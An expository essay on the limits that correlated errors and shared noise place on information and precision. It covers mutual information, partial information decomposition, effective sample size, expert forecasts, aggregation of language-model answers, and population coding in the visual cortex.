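The proof applies the chain rule twice to the information that Z and the observations together carry about H. If Z is counted first, it contributes I(H; Z) and the observations add nothing. If the observations are counted first, they contribute I(H; E₁, …, Eₙ), and Z adds the remainder, which can't be negative. The total is the same in either order, so the observations can't carry more information about H than Z does. This is the data-processing inequality. It also implies that no calculation on a set of data can increase its mutual information with anything else.

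Suppose a detective wants to know whether a digit on a license plate was a 3 or an 8. Both are equally likely, and the only record is one blurred print, which has a 20% chance of showing the wrong digit. The print provides 0.28 bits of information about the digit. The detective photographs it repeatedly with a poor camera, and each photograph has an independent 10% chance of misrepresenting what the print shows. One photograph provides 0.17 bits, three provide 0.25 and ten provide just under 0.28. Taking more photographs reduces the uncertainty about what the print shows, but not the chance that the print is wrong.

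Treating the photographs as independent evidence about the plate would greatly overstate their strength. Each one has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8 to 1. If ten photographs all show an 8, multiplying their ratios gives roughly 35,000 to 1 in favor of an 8, while the correct ratio is 4 to 1. For stronger evidence, the detective needs a source that doesn't come from the print, such as the original negative. The same limit applies when many people report the same forecast.

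The two ceilings together give a firmer version of titotal's argument about the apple. Suppose which theory is true affects the video only through the apple's position to the nearest pixel. The entropy of Z is then at most the 55 bits calculated earlier, so the video provides at most 55 bits about which theory is true. The real figure must be much lower, because the rival theories predict nearly identical positions.

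### Two useless coins that answer a question together

So far, the second observation has always provided less information than it would have alone, but it can also provide more. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin out of sight, and H is the hypothesis that the coins landed differently, a relation logicians call exclusive-or. Learning that the first coin landed heads leaves the probability of H at 50%, so it provides zero bits about H. The second coin alone would also provide zero bits. But once the first coin is known, the second determines whether H is true, so it provides one full bit.

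The coins are independent of each other, but they are not conditionally independent given H. For anyone who knows that they landed differently, one result determines the other. The chain rule shows how both kinds of dependence affect the total:

I(H; A, B) = I(H; A) + I(H; B) − I(A; B) + I(A; B | H)

Overall dependence between the observations reduces the total information they carry about H, while dependence that remains when H is known increases it. Copying creates both kinds of dependence, but the reduction is larger than the increase.

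| Observations | Sum of what each provides alone | Dependence overall (subtract) | Dependence given H (add) | Information from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fresh sensor readings | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Second reading copies half the time | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Second reading always copies | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Two coins, H is "they differ" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The one bit from the coins is pure synergy. Redundancy is the information about H that one observation repeats from another. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate synergy and redundancy with two letters. If both contain the same message, the second is redundant. The pair is synergistic if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, because neither is useful alone.

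### Why redundancy has no agreed formula

Subtracting the total from the sum of the separate amounts shows whether redundancy or synergy is larger, but not how much there is of each. Researchers traditionally used this difference, called co-information, to measure both at once. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that it equals redundancy minus synergy. As *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) points out, the two can be present together, so they can cancel.

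For example, suppose that A reports how one coin landed, B reports how another landed, and H is the pair of results. Each report provides one bit about H, and together they provide two, with no apparent overlap. Suppose instead that there are three coins, and H consists of how the first landed and whether the other two match. A reports the first and second coins, and B reports the first and third. Each report again provides one bit about H, and together they provide two. But here both reports provide the same bit, which is how the first coin landed, and only comparing them shows whether the other two match. Co-information is zero in both cases.

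Williams and Beer proposed to divide the total into four parts: redundancy R, synergy S, and the unique information U that each source has by itself. The parts have to satisfy three equations:

I(H; A) = R + U(A)

I(H; B) = R + U(B)

I(H; A, B) = R + U(A) + U(B) + S

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, and the shortfall grows quickly as sources are added. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) gives 18 parts and 7 equations for three sources, and 166 parts and 15 equations for four. Solving for the parts requires an added definition, usually of redundancy, and the rest follows from it.

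Williams and Beer's definition takes each possible value of H, finds the source that provides the least information about that value, and averages those minimums. If A and B each report a separate coin flip and H is the pair of results, each source provides one bit about every value of H, so the formula counts one bit of redundancy even though the flips are independent. The formula compares only amounts of information, so it can count different information as redundant. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a different measure, based on geometry, that satisfies the identity property. This property requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when H is the pair of sources. For independent flips, the mutual information is zero.

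That requirement seems reasonable, but *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that with three sources it is incompatible with Williams and Beer's basic rules if none of the parts may be negative. In a simple example, A and B are fair coin flips, a third coin C is placed heads up if they differ and tails up if they match, and H is all three results. Any two results determine the third, so H has two bits of entropy. Each coin's bit is available either from that coin or from the other two together. Any two of the coins are independent, so by the identity property they share nothing, and these are three separate parts of one bit each. They add up to three bits, but the total is only two, so some other part has to be negative.

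*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) concludes from such cases that the rule requiring the parts to add up to the whole has to change. Matthias and colleagues found a conflict that doesn't depend on the identity property at all. They proved that three ordinary features of information can't all carry over to the parts:

- No part is negative.
- Redundancy about a pair of things equals redundancy about the first plus redundancy about the second given the first.
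- Renaming the outcomes changes nothing.

They compare their result to Arrow's theorem that no ranked voting system can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed measures and report no consensus. Some researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, while others let the labels of the outcomes matter.

The dispute over how to measure redundancy makes little difference to an ideal reasoner. The total information and every entry in the ledger have exact definitions, and a reasoner with all the observations can update on them without deciding how much of the total to call redundant. A formula for redundancy matters more to someone describing how a system works, such as a neuroscientist asking whether two brain cells carry the same signal.

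### What a limited reasoner can extract

Mutual information measures how much a reasoner with unlimited computing power could learn from the data. A real reasoner may learn much less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used public-key system. Given the public key, the encrypted text determines the original, so both versions have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. But a reader who can't break the encryption learns almost nothing from the encrypted version.

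Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as how much an observation improves the best prediction available from a given set of methods. If the set includes every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller set, computation such as decryption can create usable information, which violates the data-processing inequality. Usable information still can't exceed mutual information if the methods include the correct starting probabilities.

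Limited computation also makes the compression ceiling harder to find. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string of binary digits that, if cryptographers are right, no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. A million digits produced by a known generator from a 256-digit seed have an entropy of at most 256 bits, but ordinary compression software won't shorten them. That a file doesn't compress is therefore weak evidence that it contains much information.

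In theory, the chain rule gives the same total information in any order, but Finzi and colleagues point out that in practice language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. They propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data and excludes whatever looks random to that learner. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in physics, also treats data order as important for such learners, with consequences for how researchers should sequence experiments.

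More computing power wouldn't raise the 55-bit limit on the information in the apple's position across three frames. Even if the limit for the light in the video is high, it might not be feasible to compute the laws of physics from the pixels.

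## Why precision stops improving when observations share an error

Someone measuring a temperature or an apple's acceleration usually wants to know how far the answer is likely to be from the truth. The standard advice is to average many measurements, because their errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the average of a hundred readings typically has a tenth of the error of a single reading. But if the readings share even a small part of their error, taking more of them soon stops improving the average.

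### The variance of an average

Suppose n thermometers hang in the same room. Each shows the true temperature plus an error that is zero on average and has variance σ². The variance is the average squared error, and its square root σ, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. Every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two errors move together.

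The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n terms in which an error multiplies itself, which average σ² each, and n(n−1) terms in which two different errors multiply each other, which average ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

When the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to σ²/n. If ρ is positive, the term (1−ρ)/n still shrinks as n grows, but the other term, ρ, doesn't depend on n.

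If σ is 1 degree and ρ is 0.1, the average of a hundred thermometers has a standard deviation of 0.33 degrees, compared with 0.10 if their errors were independent. Using a million thermometers with the same correlation only reduces the standard deviation to 0.32.

A correlation like this could arise if one factory made all the thermometers and calibrated them against the same slightly inaccurate standard. Each error then has a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the individual part. The shared part is easy to overlook because its standard deviation is 0.32 degrees, compared with 0.95 for the individual part. Comparing the thermometers with one another won't reveal it, since it shifts all their readings by the same amount.

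### The effective number of observations

An average of this many independent readings would have the same variance as the average of the dependent ones. Setting σ² divided by the effective number equal to the variance above gives:

effective number = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

If ρ is positive, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as n increases and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred observations are worth 9.17 independent ones, and the limit is 10. Vallejos and Osorio, in *Effective Sample Size of Spatial Process Models*, give the same figure for a hundred observations and call the reduction "quite severe".

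| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 observations | Worth of 100 | Worth of 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Most of the benefit comes early. At a correlation of 0.1, nine observations reach half the ceiling. The second observation adds as much as 0.82 of an independent observation, the tenth adds 0.26, and the hundredth adds less than 0.01.

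For a plain average, the formula still holds when the correlations differ, as long as ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs. Spreading the observations over several sources can therefore help a great deal, because it lowers the mean correlation. Suppose the hundred thermometers come from ten factories, ten from each, and only thermometers from the same factory share an error. Each group of ten is worth 5.3 independent thermometers, so all hundred are worth about 53, compared with only 9 if they all came from one factory.

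Negative correlations have the opposite effect. If one reading tends to be too high when the other is too low, their errors cancel more than independent errors would. The average of two readings with a correlation of −0.5 is as precise as the average of four independent ones.

### A limit on every method

Taking the median instead of the average doesn't get past the ceiling on precision, and neither does leaving out the extreme readings before averaging. If a shared error adds half a degree to every reading, it adds half a degree to both results.

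Applying Bayes' theorem doesn't reduce the variance derived above. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, considers a decision-maker who knows σ and ρ, has no prior information about the quantity, and receives equally accurate forecasts whose errors follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several related quantities). The best estimate is then the simple average of the forecasts, and the decision-maker's remaining uncertainty has that same variance.

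The bottleneck ceiling from the previous section explains why this limit doesn't depend on the bell curve. The readings depend on the temperature only through the sum of the temperature and the shared error. Infinitely many readings could reveal that sum exactly, but not how much of it was temperature. Suppose that before any reading, uncertainty about the temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the errors also follow bell curves, one reading provides 3.3 bits of information, a hundred provide 4.92 and an unlimited number provide 4.98. A hundred independent readings would provide 6.6 bits.

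To improve precision further, the reasoner needs information about the shared error itself, which may let them subtract it. More observations of the same kind don't provide this information, so a very large survey can be badly wrong if its sample is biased.

### The value of another expert

The ceiling is best known from work on expert advice. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) asked how much a decision-maker gains from several sources whose errors are related. They focused on jointly normal errors because the mathematics is manageable and they expected normality to be a reasonable approximation in practice. Winkler had already developed such a model in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* and found that the combined forecast was quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

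Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains how Clemen and Winkler calculated a decision-maker's remaining uncertainty after consulting a group of equally correlated experts. Clemen and Winkler then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty. The result is the formula for the effective number of observations, applied to experts instead of thermometers. They described the upper limits on precision as "remarkably low". For example, if the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, an unlimited number of them are equivalent to 1.25 independent experts.

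They also studied the value of information, meaning how much it improves a decision. They found that each further source can be worth much less than the one before. Even with unlimited sources, the total can stay well below the value of perfect information, which is the value of knowing the truth.

Suppose a grain buyer's losses are proportional to the squared error in an estimate of the harvest. The buyer's own uncertainty has the same variance as one expert's error, and all the errors follow bell curves. The table shows how much of the value of perfect information the buyer gets by consulting experts.

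| Experts consulted | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 54% |
| 10 | 91% | 55% |
| No limit | 100% | 56% |

If each expert charges 6% of the value of perfect information, the buyer should hire three independent experts but only one correlated expert. The first expert is equally useful in both cases.

Correlations this high do occur among real experts. Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual sales of advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Some of this agreement may come from the experts all tracking the truth, as with the two thermometers on the porch, but only the correlation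 between their errors belongs in the formula.

The ceiling of 1/ρ also assumes that the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, agree that an additional correlated expert usually contributes very little. But they show that Clemen and Winkler's general formula gives bizarre results when some experts' errors can almost be calculated from the others'. Nobody knows the correlations exactly, and near that point a small mistake in them can change the answer greatly.

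### Thirty answers worth about one

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the ceiling with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small language models to 529 questions and measured each error in powers of ten. They split the errors into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varied from answer to answer.

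For the median model, the common part accounted for 90.6% of the variance across questions. By the formula, thirty answers from a model with that share are worth 1.1 independent answers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined thirty answers, the typical error was only 1.7% smaller than that of a single answer. They calculated that it would have fallen by 74% to 79% if each model's answers had been independent and correct on average for every question.

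Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average error on each question and found that the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. The answers scattered independently around the wrong value. Within one question, the average error is a bias, but across many questions it appears as correlation, because all thirty answers are too high on some questions and too low on others.

Using different models helped only a little, because their errors still had a correlation of about 0.59. At that correlation, thirty answers give about as much precision as 1.65 independent ones. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the error they shared unchanged.

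### Readings close together in time

Every pair of thermometer readings was equally correlated, however many readings there were. When readings are taken in sequence, neighboring ones often have similar errors, while distant ones are nearly independent. The average correlation over all pairs then falls as the series gets longer, and precision has no fixed limit.

When a digital display shows the average of the last five measurements, each measurement affects five successive readings, so sixty readings are worth only about twelve independent ones. Zięba (2010) uses this example in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, a review of the subject. Researchers had been working out corrections for this dependence since at least 1935, often without knowing of one another's work, and Zięba lists ten other names for the effective number of observations.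 Many were meteorologists, whose data are notorious for it.

In the most common model, successive errors have a correlation φ, errors two steps apart have φ², errors three steps apart have φ³, and so on. Each reading then overlaps with those on both sides by a total of about 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …), which equals 2φ/(1−φ). Adding 1 for the reading itself gives (1+φ)/(1−φ), the factor by which the variance of the average exceeds σ²/n. For a series much longer than the range of the correlation, this means that:

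effective number ≈ n(1−φ)/(1+φ)

A thousand readings with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbors are therefore about as informative as 5 independent readings. The exact figure for a plain average is 5.6, because the approximation ignores that readings near the ends have fewer neighbors. Vallejos and Osorio's formula for the best possible weighted average gives 6.0. That average gives the first and last readings a hundred times as much weight as each of the others, but it adds the equivalent of less than half an independent reading.

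### Sampling faster and watching longer

Suppose someone stands on a bathroom scale and sways a little, so the reading wanders around their weight. The correlation time τ is how far apart two readings must be for the correlation between their errors to fall to about 0.37. If τ is one second and the scale takes a hundred readings per second, the errors in consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.99. At that rate, the thousand readings in the example above would take ten seconds.

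Taking the readings faster makes almost no difference. At a thousand readings per second, the same ten seconds produce 10,000 readings, but neighboring errors now have a correlation of 0.999 and the effective number is still about 5. Even one reading per second, ten in all, would be worth about 4.6. For a fixed period T, the effective number approaches:

ceiling for a fixed period ≈ T / 2τ

(This works only when T is many times longer than τ. If they are equal, it gives half an observation, although a single reading is always worth one.)

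Observing for longer improves precision. A hundred readings carry as much information as about 5 independent ones if they all come from the same ten seconds, but as much as about 46 if they are taken once a second for a hundred seconds. Zięba gives an example with a correlation time of 0.239 seconds and a total observation time of 286 seconds. A thousand readings are then equivalent to 536 independent ones, and ten thousand to 598. Sampling even faster would not raise this noticeably, but doubling the observation time would double the limit.

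A shared error is worse than serial correlation because it doesn't average out, however long you keep observing. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, averaging an hour of readings will remove the effect of swaying but not the two kilos. Vallejos and Osorio prove that, for more than two observations, a given positive correlation always reduces precision more when it applies to every pair than when it applies only to neighbors and fades with distance. With a hundred observations and a correlation of 0.5, the best average is as precise as an average of 34 independent observations if the correlation fades, and just under 2 if it doesn't.

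Whether an error averages out can depend on how long the measurements continue. If the scale's calibration drifts up and down over several weeks, readings taken within ten seconds effectively share the same error, but the drift largely averages out over ten years of daily weighing.

### How precisely a video shows an apple's acceleration

Taking more frames of the falling apple reduces the effect of random errors but not of an error that all the frames share. Suppose a webcam takes a frame every 1/30 of a second, and each measurement of the apple's height has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, which is optimistic for an ordinary webcam.

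Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the apple's positions in three successive frames, measured downward, and let Δ be the time between frames. The speed is (y₂ − y₁)/Δ over the first interval and (y₃ − y₂)/Δ over the second. The acceleration is the change in speed divided by Δ:

acceleration = (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃) / Δ²

*Spectrum radial velocity analyser (SERVAL)* (2017), a paper about measuring the motion of stars, derives the same expression by fitting a parabola through three evenly spaced points.

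For an apple accelerating at 9.81 m/s², the quantity in parentheses is 10.9 mm. The three random errors contribute variances of 1, 4 and 1 square millimeters, because doubling the middle error quadruples its variance. The total variance is 6 mm², so the standard deviation is √6 mm, or about 2.4 mm. Dividing by Δ² gives an uncertainty of ±2.2 m/s², which is about 22% of the acceleration measured from three frames.

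With more frames, the best method is to fit the parabola that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Particle physicists do much the same when they measure how far a charged particle's track bends, and *An extension of the Gluckstern formulas for multiple scattering* (2018) sets out the general equations. For n evenly spaced frames with independent errors of size σ, they give:

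random error in acceleration = (σ/Δ²) × √(720 / [n(n²−1)(n²−4)])

For three frames this gives ±2.2 m/s² again, and for sixteen it gives ±0.024, about ninety times better. Ordinary averaging would improve the result by a factor of only 2.3. Most of the gain comes from watching longer, because the distance the apple falls due to its acceleration grows with the square of the time. Three frames spread over the same half second would give ±0.039.

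So far the calculation assumes that someone knows how many millimeters each pixel represents. Suppose they estimate this from the apple's width and their estimate has an error of 2%, which for an apple 80 mm wide is an error of 1.6 mm. All the distances are then wrong by 2%, and so is the acceleration. This adds an uncertainty of 0.02 × 9.81, or about ±0.2 m/s², however many frames follow. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

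total variance = (σ²/Δ⁴) × 720 / [n(n²−1)(n²−4)] + (0.02 × 9.81)²

| Frames | Time covered | Random error (m/s²) | Total error with a 2% scale error (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 s | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.10 s | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.20 s | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.50 s | 0.024 | 0.20 |
| 31 | 1.00 s | 0.005 | 0.20 |

By the seventh frame, the two errors are equally large. After that the scale error dominates, and you can't detect it from the apple's motion, because a parabola stretched by 2% is still a parabola. An error in the frame rate has a similar effect. If the time between frames is wrong by 1%, the acceleration is wrong by about 2%. An error that moves every position down by the same amount has no effect on the acceleration, because it cancels in y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃. A viewer who didn't know the size of anything in the picture could only say that the apple accelerates at about 0.14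 apple widths per frame per frame.

The calculation supports titotal's remark that an AI would learn little new from frame 21, but only because of the error in the scale. With a 2% scale error, the frame reduces the total uncertainty in the acceleration by only 0.05%. If the scale were exact, it would reduce the uncertainty by about 11%.

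## When a reasoner can correct for dependence

A person can weigh a suitcase correctly on a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high by stepping on it with the suitcase, stepping on it again without, and subtracting the second reading from the first. Both readings contain the same error, so it cancels. Averaging repeated readings of the person's own weight would not remove it.

### Subtracting shared noise

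Suppose two measurements have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. Then:

variance of the average = σ²(1+ρ)/2

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1−ρ)

The variance of the difference is 2σ² − 2ρσ², because each error contributes σ² and their correlation subtracts 2ρσ². If σ is 1 kg and ρ is 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 kg, compared with 1.41 kg for independent errors. The same correlation raises the standard deviation of the average from 0.71 kg to 0.97 kg.

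*Adaptive noise cancelling* (Widrow, Glover and colleagues, 1975) turned subtraction into a general method for cleaning up signals using two inputs. In a cockpit, for example, one microphone might pick up both the pilot's voice and the engine, while another next to the engine picks up only the engine. The second microphone alone provides no information about what the pilot is saying, so its value comes entirely from synergy with the first.

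The engine rarely sounds the same at both microphones, so the system has to filter the second input before subtracting it. It can find the right filter without knowing what the voice sounds like. If the voice is unrelated to the engine noise, then on average:

power of the output = power of the voice + power of the remaining noise

The filter doesn't affect the first term, so whichever setting makes the output quietest also leaves the least noise. (This fails if the second microphone picks up some of the voice, because the system then subtracts part of the signal too.)

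If the noise in one input has a correlation of r with the noise in the other, the best subtraction leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the noise power. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, and 0.99 leaves 2%. Some applications need a correlation much closer to 1. A patent for *ECG enhancement by adaptive cancellation of electrosurgical interference* deals with electric scalpels, whose interference in a patient's heart monitor has about a billion times the power of the heartbeat. Subtraction alone would bring the interference down to the level of the heartbeat only if r were within half a billionth of 1. Even small movements by the patient alter the interference, so the filter also has to keep readjusting.

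One reference may not capture all of the noise. Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen record both her heartbeat and the fetus's, and an electrode on her chest can serve as the reference for hers. Sulas, Urru and colleagues (2019) compared filters that used one reference with filters that used several. Filters with only one reference could not detect the fetal heartbeats accurately enough, whichever lead supplied it. This is probably because the mother's heartbeat has a different shape at each electrode, so no single recording can reproduce what reaches the abdomen.

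### Noise that imitates the signal

Subtraction also works when both sensors respond to the signal, as long as they respond by different amounts. Suppose the first reads x plus some noise and the second reads 0.9x plus the same noise. The difference is 0.1x, and multiplying it by ten gives x exactly. If both sensors read x plus the same noise, the difference is zero and no calculation on the readings can separate x from the noise.

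Neuroscientists worked out the general condition while trying to explain a puzzle about vision. A nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex responds a little differently each time the monkey sees the same moving dots, yet a single cell often distinguishes directions of motion about as well as the whole monkey does. Averaging many cells should make the monkey much better than any one of them. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of cells simultaneously and found that their random variations had an average correlation of 0.12. Even this weak correlation substantially limits the benefit of averaging. An average of a hundred such cells is only as precise as an average of 7.8 independent ones, and adding more cells cannot raise that number above the 1/ρ ceiling of 8.3. Some researchers concluded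 that the brain would gain nothing from pooling more than about a hundred cells.

Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, objected that the brain doesn't have to take an average. Suppose half of the cells fire more when the dots move right and the other half fire more when they move left. Subtracting the second group from the first preserves the signal and cancels the shared noise. For N cells, adding half the responses and subtracting the other half gives:

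variance = σ²(1−ρ)/N

This variance keeps falling as N grows. With a hundred cells and a correlation of 0.12, it is 0.0088σ², compared with 0.129σ² for the plain average. Abbott and Dayan showed that a uniform correlation limits accuracy only if all the cells respond to the stimulus in the same way. As the correlation approaches 1, even a slight difference in how they respond lets a reasoner calculate the noise and remove it.

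In *Information-limiting correlations*, Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014) showed that the noise no weighting can remove is noise that changes the whole population's activity exactly as a small change in the stimulus would. For example, if jitter tilts an image on a screen by a degree, every cell responds to the tilted image, and a million more cells exposed to the same screen would respond to the same wrong angle.

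The resulting limit follows from adding two variances. Neuroscientists measure precision by linear Fisher information, which is 1 divided by the smallest error variance that any unbiased weighted sum of the responses can achieve. Let I₀ be the information the population would have without this kind of noise. The noise shifts the apparent stimulus by a random amount with variance ε. The cells measure the shifted stimulus with an error variance of 1/I₀, and the shifted stimulus differs from the true one with a variance of ε. The errors are independent, so:

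1/I = 1/I₀ + ε

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

The information I stays below 1/ε, however large I₀ becomes. If ε is 0.01, raising I₀ from 10 to 100 raises I from 9 to 50, but raising I₀ further to 10,000 only brings I to 99.

The ceiling on averaging is a special case. When n thermometers hang in one room, every reading rises by one degree if the temperature does, and also if their shared error does. The shared error therefore imitates the signal perfectly, and ε is its variance, ρσ². The individual errors have variance (1−ρ)σ², so I₀ is n/[(1−ρ)σ²]. Putting both into the formula gives:

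1/I = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

This is the variance of the average from the previous section. One thermometer provides information 1/σ², so the ceiling of 1/(ρσ²) is 1/ρ times as much.

In the video of the falling apple, the 2% error in the scale also looks exactly like gravity that is 2% stronger. A coin of known size, filmed at the same distance as the apple, would act as a reference.

### Looking for the ceiling in mice

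There is good reason to expect this kind of noise in the brain. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that the cortex receives its input from a smaller population of cells and inherits any noise in that input. The bottleneck ceiling therefore applies here too, with the input as the bottleneck.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues warned that the limiting noise would be hard to find because it is probably very small and hidden by correlations that do no harm. For a rough idea of how small it could be, suppose it takes 20,000 cells to reach 95% of the ceiling, and the rest of the noise is independent. By the formula, I₀ is then 19/ε, and the limiting noise gives each pair of cells a correlation of about 19/20,000, or about 0.001, which is less than a hundredth of the average that Zohary and colleagues measured.

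In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for the ceiling indirectly, by measuring how information grows with the number of cells. They showed four awake mice faint stripes moving in one of eight directions. Over 16 sessions, they recorded between 273 and 386 cells at once in the primary visual cortex, and calculated how well a weighted sum of the responses could distinguish pairs of directions.

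As a first test, they shuffled each cell's responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus, separately for each cell. This leaves each cell's behavior unchanged but destroys the correlations between cells. In the shuffled data, information grew in proportion to the number of cells. In the real data, each additional cell contributed less than the one before, and the total information was lower.

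Shuffling shows that the correlations cost information, but not that there is a ceiling. If I₀ grows in proportion to the number of cells N, so that I₀ = cN, the formula becomes:

1/I = 1/(cN) + ε

A plot of 1/I against 1/N should then be a straight line that meets the vertical axis at ε. Kafashan and colleagues found nearly perfect straight lines that all met the axis significantly above zero. The region has hundreds of thousands of cells, and they estimated that tens of thousands would provide 95% of the maximum information.

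About 30% of the recorded cells could provide 90% of the information for distinguishing one pair of directions, but the same cells provided only about 55% of the information for another pair, so the redundancy was not due to one small group of informative cells. In a separate experiment with two more mice, Kafashan and colleagues varied the contrast of the stripes. Higher contrast increased the information in the recorded cells in most comparisons in four sessions, and the estimated ceiling also rose in three of those sessions. These increases would be expected if the limit comes from the input.

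The estimate still extrapolates from a curve measured on fewer than 400 cells to tens of thousands. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion using another group's recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 cells in each of five mice. They separated the noise into patterns of joint activity, then measured each pattern's strength and its overlap with the signal in random samples of different sizes. The strongest patterns overlapped with the signal, but not enough to create a ceiling on information. In one mouse, information grew roughly as the number of cells to the power 0.52, so doubling the number of cells adds about 43%.

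Moosavi and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have seen a ceiling that wasn't there. The straight-line test assumes that I₀ grows in proportion to N, but I₀ could follow any other rising curve. Since ε is unknown too, a formula with a ceiling can fit a limited range of data very well even if there is no ceiling. They also tested a method from another study that had reported a ceiling. The method keeps only the main patterns of activity, and it found a ceiling even in simulated data that had none.

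Their own conclusion also relies on extrapolation, since it depends on the same patterns continuing in populations larger than any they measured. They acknowledge that their theory leaves out the limit on information from the retina. The cortex can't have more information about an image than the eye sends it, so there must be a limit in a real brain. It is uncertain whether the visual cortex has enough cells to come near that limit. The larger recordings make that less likely than it seemed in 2021, although the two experiments used different stimuli.

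The mathematics behind the ceiling has held up better than the measurements. Moreno-Bote and colleagues had proved only for certain kinds of noise that information can't be limited unless part of the noise imitates the signal. Moosavi and colleagues extended the proof to growing samples from any fixed population, showing that if the information keeps rising toward a limit, the noise must include such a part. They also showed that a cell that doesn't respond to the stimulus can add information if its noise is correlated with that of other cells. Such a cell works like the microphone next to the engine. Kafashan and colleagues kept these cells, about a third of the total, in their analysis for the same reason.

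A decoder can benefit from correlations between cells only if it takes them into account. *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions*, a study of two brain areas that process motion, found that correlations made it harder to distinguish directions. Even so, decoders that had learned the correlations did better than decoders that ignored them.

### When the law itself causes the dependence

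Frames of a falling apple also depend on each other for a reason that has nothing to do with errors. If Δ is the time between frames and g is the acceleration, each position follows from the two before it:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + gΔ²

The viewer wants to learn this dependence. A thousand snapshots, each taken at an unknown moment in a different fall, would be independent, but they wouldn't show the apple's acceleration.

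The simplest version of this problem has one variable. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, and x is how far the room is above or below it. Every minute a fraction a of the deviation remains, while drafts and sunshine add a fresh random disturbance:

next x = a × current x + disturbance

If a is 0.99, consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.99, and a thousand readings estimate the average temperature only about as precisely as 5 independent ones would. But a reasoner can estimate a by using each reading to predict the next and choosing the value of a that predicts best. The errors in those predictions come from the disturbances, which are independent even though the temperatures are not.

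Let σ² be the variance of one disturbance. The deviations build up until their variance is σ²/(1−a²), so a room that forgets slowly wanders further from its set temperature. This makes it easier to see what fraction of a deviation remains a minute later. For T readings, the typical error is:

error in a ≈ √[(1−a²)/T]

The size of the disturbances cancels out, because larger disturbances also produce larger deviations to learn from.

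| Value of a | Worth of 1,000 readings for estimating the average temperature | Typical error in a from 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.0045 |

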